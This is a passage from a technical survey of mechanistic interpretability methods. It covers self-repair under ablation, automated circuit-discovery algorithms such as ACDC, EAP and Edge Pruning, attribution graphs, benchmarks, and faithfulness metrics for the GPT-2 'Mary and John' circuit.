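Wang and colleagues came across it while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads now wrote the right name to the output, and the researchers labelled eight of them backup name-mover heads. Only four of the eight closely resembled the name movers, and one attended mainly to the wrong name. The two negative name movers also pushed less against the right name, and one began to support it. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend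 on any single part.

McGrath and colleagues found the same thing in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They ablated whole layers on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

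Rushing and Nanda then studied single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia 1B. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, meaning the part of its output that goes straight to that logit:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

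Part of the effect comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ(direct effect)

With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no later head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Zero ablation shortens the residual stream most reliably. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio was above one every time under zero ablation and 91% of the time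 under resample ablation. They therefore suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm factor fixed.

### Backup and erasure

Another part of self-repair comes from components that partly cancel what earlier ones write. Rushing and Nanda call this erasure, and its disappearance after an ablation anti-erasure. It can produce exactly the same measurement as a backup:

- Erasure: a head adds 1.0 to the right logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head removes both, so the logit falls by 0.3.
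- Backup: a head adds 1.0 and a later head adds nothing. Ablating the first head causes the later one to add 0.7, so the logit again falls by 0.3.

In the erasure case, 0.3 correctly measures the head's net contribution to the intact model, but in the backup case it understates the contribution by 0.7. We can distinguish the two cases only by checking what the later component does before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of the repair, and that most of them had been suppressing the correct token before the ablation. The neurons involved in the repair varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

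### Conditional co-ablation

Single ablations are poor at finding backups. A backup that does nothing until another head fails looks just like a head that does nothing at all. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of main heads that the researcher supplies. For a main set S and a candidate head u, the steps are:

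1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate u alone and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
3. Ablate S alone and record the logits.
4. Ablate S and u together, and record how the logits differ from those in step 3. Call this change δ(u | S).
5. Compute score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)].

E measures the size of a change by taking the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and averaging over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change because it leaves the probabilities the same. In the toy model where either head suffices, ablating B has no effect if A is present but a large effect if A has been removed. B therefore scores high, and an irrelevant head scores zero.

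Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S and the remaining 141 heads as candidates. Ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Measuring the candidates only after removing the name movers gave 75.8%, so most of the improvement came from comparing the intact and ablated models. The score performed similarly well under mean ablation (97.4%) and resample ablation (96.1%).

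For a stricter random control than usual, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall disturbance of the output. With these sets as S, the score ranked backups above other heads only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

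Gong and colleagues tested whether the heads they had found carried out the repair by ablating the name movers and holding the eight top-scoring heads at their original outputs. Holding these heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

Agreement with the documented backups is weaker evidence than it seems. A much simpler score, which checks whether a head's output tends to be large when the name movers' outputs are, reached 93% without any ablation. The reference list is also somewhat arbitrary, since Wang and colleagues applied a 2% threshold and left out heads they had already classified. Only four of the method's top eight heads are on the list. On other groups of heads and another task, the score agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank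 correlation was only 0.12. The method is well supported for finding candidates in this circuit, but much less so for predicting repair in general.

### Whether backups switch on

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until an ablation activates them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components respond to an earlier one all the time, and that an ablation only changes the signal they respond to, without switching anything on.

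One study tested four models on whether statements were true, pairing each true statement with a false one. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the model's preference for the right verdict. The study then set these neurons to chosen values on a scale λ, where +1 is the value for the statement itself, −1 is the value for its partner, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the false one. Zero ablation then corresponds to λ = −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value for the false statement, whereas λ = 0 would only remove the distinction. If the activations were 6 and 5, zero ablation would correspond to λ = −11. So the same ablation can be a mild edit on one prompt and an extreme one on another.

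Between −1 and +1, the contribution of most later components followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at the halfway point. A negative γ means the component contributes more as the earlier signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted two intermediate values to within about 9% of each component's range, whereas a component that switched on at some threshold would have stayed flat and then risen. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

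Some of Gong and colleagues' results favour this account. As a group, the documented backups already contributed 0.57 towards the right answer before any ablation, and their contribution grew steadily as more name movers were removed. This is closer to a partly used backup than to erasure. A negative slope does not mean that a head's initial contribution was negative. Ahmad and colleagues' law also does not explain three of the ten heads, and their evidence outside GPT-2 small comes from a single true-or-false task.

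### What a well-run ablation licenses

Crosbie and Shutova replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in Llama-3-8B with their averages over English text. Doing this to the 1% of heads with the strongest induction pattern lowered accuracy at labelling repeated letter sequences, given ten examples, by 31.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for random heads in the same layers. This is a causal finding about one edit, one metric and one set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results, too, are evidence only about the set of prompts that produced them.

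A small effect supports a weaker conclusion than a large one. The head may be irrelevant, another head may do the same job, or later components may have compensated. Self-repair is usually partial, so ablating an important head often still has a noticeable effect. If 70% of the effect is restored, the remaining 30% may still stand out from the effects of other heads. But removing the three name movers in GPT-2 small together reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so ablating important heads can also have a small effect. Before calling a head unimportant for a task, researchers need to ablate it together with the heads that might replace it.

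## Methods that search for a circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but about 32,000 edges. Wang and colleagues traced its Mary and John circuit by hand, patching one path after another. Since 2023, researchers have written algorithms that automate this search. Most take a model represented as a graph, a set of clean prompts, a corrupted partner for each prompt, and a metric such as the logit difference, and return a subgraph. To run a subgraph on its own, the algorithm gives the model a clean prompt but sets every edge outside the subgraph to its value on the corrupted prompt.

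### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC measures damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The user chooses a threshold τ, and the search runs as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph and sort its nodes from the output back to the input.
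2. At the current node, remove one incoming edge temporarily.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit researchers had found by hand.

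ACDC tests the model once per edge, so it is slow to run. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) timed it on the Mary and John task in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. On a single H100 graphics processor, it took more than five hours with 200 examples and more than eleven with 400.

Because ACDC's deletions are permanent, its result can depend on the order of the tests. In the toy model from the previous section, either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. ACDC deletes whichever head it tests first, since the other still produces the answer, and then has to keep the second. The circuit it returns contains one head and no sign that the model had two. The order did change ACDC's result on one real task.

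ACDC also tends to miss components that lower the score of the right answer. Removing a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so a search that preserves a high logit difference tends to drop it. The KL divergence counts changes in either direction, but even then ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds. Its results also depend on the replacement value. ACDC did perfectly with zeros but poorly with corrupted values on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits are known because they were compiled from short programs.

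### Estimating the effect of patching from gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the edge-by-edge tests with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), relies on gradients, which measure how fast the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass, the same calculation that networks use in training, gives the gradients for all activations at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is:

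score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the metric M with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The score estimates how much patching the edge would change M. EAP runs the model once on each prompt, does one backward pass, scores every edge and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. EAP took 21 seconds on the 200 examples that took ACDC five hours.

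An example with invented numbers shows how the estimate can fail. In it, an edge runs from an S-inhibition head to the query of a name mover that attends only to "Mary" and the first "John". The edge carries one number, z, the amount by which the attention score for "Mary" exceeds the one for "John". The share of attention on "Mary" is then a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The name mover adds 4a to Mary's logit and 4(1 − a) to John's, so the logit difference is M = 8a − 4. The value of z is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

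- True effect of patching: on the clean prompt a = 0.953 and M = 3.62. With z set to 0, a = 0.5 and M = 0. The change is −3.62.
- EAP's estimate: the gradient at z = 3 is 8a(1 − a) = 0.36, so the score is (0 − 3) × 0.36 = −1.08.

EAP's estimate is less than a third of the actual effect. On the clean prompt, the name mover already gives "Mary" 95% of its attention, so a slight change in z barely changes M. Most of the drop in M comes as z approaches 0.

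Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. They call the method EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

The vectors x and x′ are the token encodings of the clean and corrupted prompts, so the model runs on m blends of the two. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. In the example, if z changes linearly with the blend, the five points are z = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradients there are 1.83, 1.42, 0.97, 0.61 and 0.36, which average 1.04, so the score is −3 × 1.04 = −3.12. With more points the score would approach −3.62, because the total change in a function between two points is the integral of its gradient. In a real network, more points would not make the score for a single edge exact, because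 blending the prompts changes every activation, not only the one on that edge.

Averaging gradients along the path also makes it possible to use the KL divergence as the metric. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model is being compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. EAP would therefore score every edge zero, but the blended prompts give nonzero gradients.

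EAP can also overestimate effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that its scores were about twice as large as the effects measured by true patching and agreed with them only weakly (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. To pick out a circuit's edges, a method needs to rank the most important ones well, and it can do that even if it estimates the size of their effects poorly.

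Hanna and colleagues found a similar pattern for EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Its total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, but its scores correlated better with those from true patching (above 0.8 on every task) and agreed with them more often about the few dozen most important edges. The difference was large for subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". EAP's circuits reproduced none of this behaviour until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the token encodings to the first MLP layer too low. EAP-IG had no such advantage on the Mary and John task when the metric was the logit difference. Circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by true patching passed 80%.

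Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default among the thirteen search methods in their software library. All the gradient methods in the library need a corrupted version of each prompt, which can be hard to write for ordinary data. Two other methods, IBCircuit and CD-T, need only clean prompts. EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG, chooses the path between the clean and corrupted prompts step by step to avoid regions where the gradient is near zero, which takes about twice as much computation.

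### Learning which edges to keep

EAP scores each edge as if all the others were intact. Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning instead searches for a good set of edges together. It gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1, which mixes the clean and corrupted signals. The input to component i becomes:

Σⱼ [mⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − mⱼᵢ) y′ⱼ]

In this formula, yⱼ is the current output of an earlier component j, y′ⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and mⱼᵢ is the mask on the edge from j to i. The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty pushes the number of edges down. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues also added a mask for each whole component, because the search had trouble reaching small circuits with edge masks alone.

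They compared the three methods on the Mary and John task, with each method removing about 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning took hardly any longer on the large dataset because the number of optimisation steps stayed the same. The comparison did not include EAP-IG.

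Edge Pruning also works on much larger models, though it needed 32 H100 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. On prompts that gave instructions but no examples, a circuit of 1,041 edges evaluated true-or-false logic expressions with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit and the model gave the same answer on only 90% of the prompts, so they disagreed more often than their similar accuracy suggests. A circuit of a thousand edges is also still difficult to interpret.

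A flexible search may find a circuit that matches the model's outputs but isn't the one the model uses. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* tested an earlier mask-learning method on control networks with reset weights, which should contain no circuit for the task. The method still had some success there, more than ACDC did. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the size and accuracy of their circuits varied little with the starting masks, but circuits of the same size and accuracy can contain different edges. Because all these searches average over their prompts, a mixed dataset can produce a blend of several circuits, so some researchers group the prompts first.

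### Attribution graphs

MLP layers make it hard to find a circuit more detailed than one made of attention heads and whole layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a meaningful feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A transcoder avoids this problem by standing in for the MLP layer. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input, using many units of which only a few are active at a time.

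Anthropic researchers built on this idea in 2025. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* describes how to replace a model's MLP layers with a more readable approximation and draw a graph of the steps behind a single answer:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder on a large amount of text. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
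2. Run the original model on one prompt, and record its attention patterns and LayerNorm factors.
3. Build a replacement model for that prompt. It uses the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, holds attention and LayerNorm at their recorded values, and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original.
4. Compute the edges. With attention and LayerNorm fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. A feature with activation 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 to a later feature contributes 1.2.
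5. Remove the weak nodes and edges, and test the remaining graph by changing features in the original model.

The method needs neither corrupted prompts nor a task, but each graph describes only one prompt. Most of the effort goes into training the transcoder. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used 589,824 features for a 12-layer model. Once a transcoder exists, users can produce graphs with the open-source library described in *Circuit-Tracer* by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues.

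Fixing the attention patterns leaves out part of the explanation. In the Mary and John circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention would show the name moving from "Mary" to the end of the sentence but not why the name movers attended to "Mary". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

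The error terms are another gap, since nobody knows what computation they stand for. Even a transcoder with small errors may misrepresent how the MLP layer works, because it learns to match the layer's outputs and may calculate them differently. Transformer Circuits Thread published a toy model of this failure in July 2025.

### Training models that have small circuits

All the methods so far analyse existing models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to be easier to analyse. They forced most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then used learned masks to find the smallest set of nodes that could still do a given task when every other node's activation was replaced with its average.

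The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predict text about equally well. In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer turns the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Researchers can follow this circuit connection by connection, which is rarely possible in an ordinary model.

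A model with fewer nonzero weights predicts text less well at the same size, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits found in sparse models may also differ from those in ordinary models, as Sheng and Fu's comparison suggests that an ordinary model may do the same task through different connections. Gao and colleagues report preliminary work on linking sparse models to existing ordinary ones.

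### Heads, neurons or features

A search can return only the kinds of units that the researcher put into the graph. If one attention head does two jobs, a graph of whole heads has one node for both. Smaller units can separate the two jobs, but there are many more of them to search and describe.

Neurons are the obvious smaller unit, but for years most researchers considered them too hard to interpret. Many seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses these features as nodes and finds the important ones with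 gradient-based estimates.

In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. He also rejects a well-known example of superposition that he and Olah had found in an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. He reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

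Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its mixture-of-experts layers on every run, the model's loss (its error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Activations simulated from the descriptions reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

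These results make neurons a serious candidate for circuit search, and searching over neurons would avoid the transcoder and its error terms. But the evidence is best for strong activations, and comparison with random text is an easy test that a vague description could pass. Cammarata says the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one thing. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

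Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) takes the older view that neurons tend to be polysemantic, and finds connections between transcoder features easier to interpret. It studies a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights, so it does not directly contradict findings about modern models. Its main result is a caution for researchers who study either neurons or transcoder features, because a large weight need not belong to any useful circuit, even between units that are easy to interpret. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to any next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection seems to be a side effect of squeezing many connections through a narrow residual stream. Researchers therefore have to measure a weight's effect on real text.

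*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than the raw entries of the model's activation vectors for locating a specific concept. The paper uses "neurons" for the entries of any activation vector, not only for the MLP units that Goodfire studied.

### How the methods rank on benchmarks

Scoring a search method requires a standard for the correct answer. Agreement with hand-found circuits is a weak standard, because people may have missed edges or included too many. One alternative is to build a model with a known circuit. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, contains transformers trained to implement chosen circuits, and Mueller and colleagues trained one for the Mary and John task. A method's score on their model is the probability that it ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge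 from outside it.

Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary models, so Mueller and colleagues evaluate circuits found in these models by their faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that remains when everything outside the circuit is patched. They compute two scores across circuits of many sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 has a larger logit difference than the model, which raises the CPR but counts as a distance of 0.5 in the CMD.

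*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on this benchmark, scored on private test sets. The first column below gives the ranking score on the model with a known circuit (higher is better), and the other columns give CMD (lower is better).

| Method | Known circuit | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
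|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP, corrupted values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

The entry by Nikankin and colleagues starts from EAP-IG scores and discards edges whose scores change sign when the training examples change. It did best or nearly best on the Mary and John task but badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama. Plain EAP with corrupted values had the best result on the difficult science questions. So no method was best on every task, and results on the Mary and John task poorly predict results on harder tasks.

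The two kinds of test also rank the methods differently. EAP with mean values came second on the known circuit but did far worse than either version of EAP-IG on the Mary and John task in both models. This is partly because the benchmark tests all circuits with corrupted values, which disadvantages a method that uses averages. The known-circuit result comes from only one artificial model, so it isn't enough to determine which ranking to trust.

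CMD also gives little weight to the smallest circuits, which are usually the ones researchers want to interpret. It averages over the proportion of edges in the circuit, from none to all of them, so circuits with fewer than 2% of the edges make up only 2% of the range. A method could score 0.02 even if its circuits of that size recovered nothing. A high CPR can be misleading as well. The best CPR on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small was 2.43, from an entry by Mondorf and colleagues that averages the scores of four methods. Averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does, probably because they left out the components that push against that name.

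### Reinforcement learning and AI agents

ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning start afresh for each behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained one policy to prune GPT-2 small's graph for many behaviours. EAP-IG first selects the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step, the policy can remove a batch of edges, remove every edge that leaves one component, or stop. It earns a reward for each edge removed and a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. (Khadka measures faithfulness by KL divergence, with 1 for a perfect match.)

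Khadka trained the policy on twelve variants of three tasks and then applied it to seven new behaviours without further training. Where earlier work had identified the important components, the circuits contained nearly all of them, for example eleven of twelve for subject–verb agreement. But the circuits were large. For a simple logic puzzle, the policy kept 1,175 edges, with a faithfulness of 0.826. Brief extra training on the puzzle reduced the circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.920. Khadka acknowledges that searching separately for each behaviour still gives smaller circuits with less computation. The policy also cannot recover an edge that EAP-IG left out of the first 3,000.

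Researchers have mostly used AI agents after the search, to work out what each component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran patching experiments, examined attention patterns and revised its explanation. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. A second model then judged whether the explanations matched the published ones.

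The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and explained them in one attempt. Either designing experiments added little, or agreement with published answers is a poor measure of what it added. Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to suspect the measure:

- The published answer may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier work describes one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that rejected the description would lose marks.
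- The model may have read the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one of the tasks.
- The model may guess. The wording of a task often suggests what its components are likely to do, so an agent can give the expected explanation without relying on its experiments.

The score also doesn't reflect how the agent reached its conclusion, so a lucky guess can score as well as a careful investigation. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a published answer. If a system labels two components as doing the same job, researchers can check whether one can replace the other inside the model.

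## Testing whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour

Much of what researchers know about testing circuits comes from work on the Mary and John prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls the circuit for this prompt the most studied in any language model. It consists of 26 attention heads, which Wang and colleagues sorted into seven classes. The table gives each head's layer and its position within the layer, both counted from zero.

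| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | which name and position to avoid |
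| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | the name it attends to |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | the names | the opposite of the name it attends to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | mostly a name, once the name movers are gone |

Information passes from the top of the table to the bottom. The induction heads locate the first "John" through the record at "went", while the duplicate-token heads find it directly. The S-inhibition heads then add the position of that first "John" and the name to the name movers' queries, which steers them towards "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

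Wang and colleagues found that the effects of the S-inhibition heads' two signals roughly add up. Let p be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. Let n be 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The sum is then:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

The formula predicts −3.30 when both signals are reversed, and the measured value was −3.16. The position seems to be relative (counted in tokens back) rather than absolute, because adding text before the sentence barely changed the logit difference.

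Parts of this account are less certain. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and they seem to affect where the S-inhibition heads attend rather than what those heads read there. Wang and colleagues also did not have time to check the duplicate-token heads' weights for signs that they detect repeats and copy positions.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the mean logit difference when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and F(M) the mean logit difference of the full model. C \ K stands for the circuit without the heads in a set K. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

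- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other circuit heads for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit 3.10. The 0.46 difference is 13% of the model's score, so people usually call the circuit 87% faithful. This figure applies to the heads at the positions in the table, because Wang and colleagues ablated the same heads at all other positions. It doesn't test the MLP layers, which they left intact.

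A faithfulness test cannot detect that a circuit omits a duplicate component. In the toy model where head A or head B alone gives a logit difference of 4, a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. But removing A from both the circuit and the model reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0, while B keeps the model's at 4, so the circuit is incomplete.

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample for completeness. When they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads from both the circuit and the model, the two still had similar scores. They then built sets one head at a time to make the scores differ as much as possible, and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. One of these sets consisted of a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous-token heads. Nobody could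 say what these heads had in common, so the test showed that the circuit was incomplete but not what was missing.

A simpler circuit, with only 13 heads and no backups, negative name movers or blurred heads, shows why completeness matters. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, and it was at least as faithful as the full circuit. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, because the model still performed well after removals that made the small circuit fail. The targeted search produced similarly large failures in both circuits.

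For minimality, Wang and colleagues found a suitable set K for every head. Without any S-inhibition heads, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24. Restoring head 8.10 raised it to 1.01, a gain of 0.77, or 22% of the model's score. The backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 contributed 0.04 each, about 1%. Removing head 9.6 after the other two name movers *raised* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counted as evidence for including the head because the criterion ignores the direction of an effect.

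The minimality results also list a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit instead of 3.10, which would make it 74% faithful rather than 87%. Wang and colleagues presumably ran the two tests under slightly different conditions.

### Scores above one and below zero

Later papers usually measure faithfulness from a baseline, F(∅), which is the score with every component ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula:

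faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

To measure completeness, it ablates the circuit and replaces F(C) with F(M \ C), the score of what remains. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This version is much easier to compute than the original, but it covers only one of the 67 million cases, the one in which K is the whole circuit. It would detect that the toy circuit left out head B, but not failures that appear only when part of the circuit is ablated, like those the targeted search found.

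Nothing in the formula keeps faithfulness between 0 and 1. Suppose that the full model scores 3.5 and the fully ablated model −0.5, so the denominator is 4:

- A circuit that scores 3.1 has a faithfulness of 3.6 / 4 = 0.9.
- A circuit without the negative name movers might score 5.1, for a faithfulness of 5.6 / 4 = 1.4. It prefers the right name more strongly than the model does.
- A circuit with the negative name movers but not the name movers might score −1.3, for a faithfulness of −0.8 / 4 = −0.2. It does worse than having no circuit at all.

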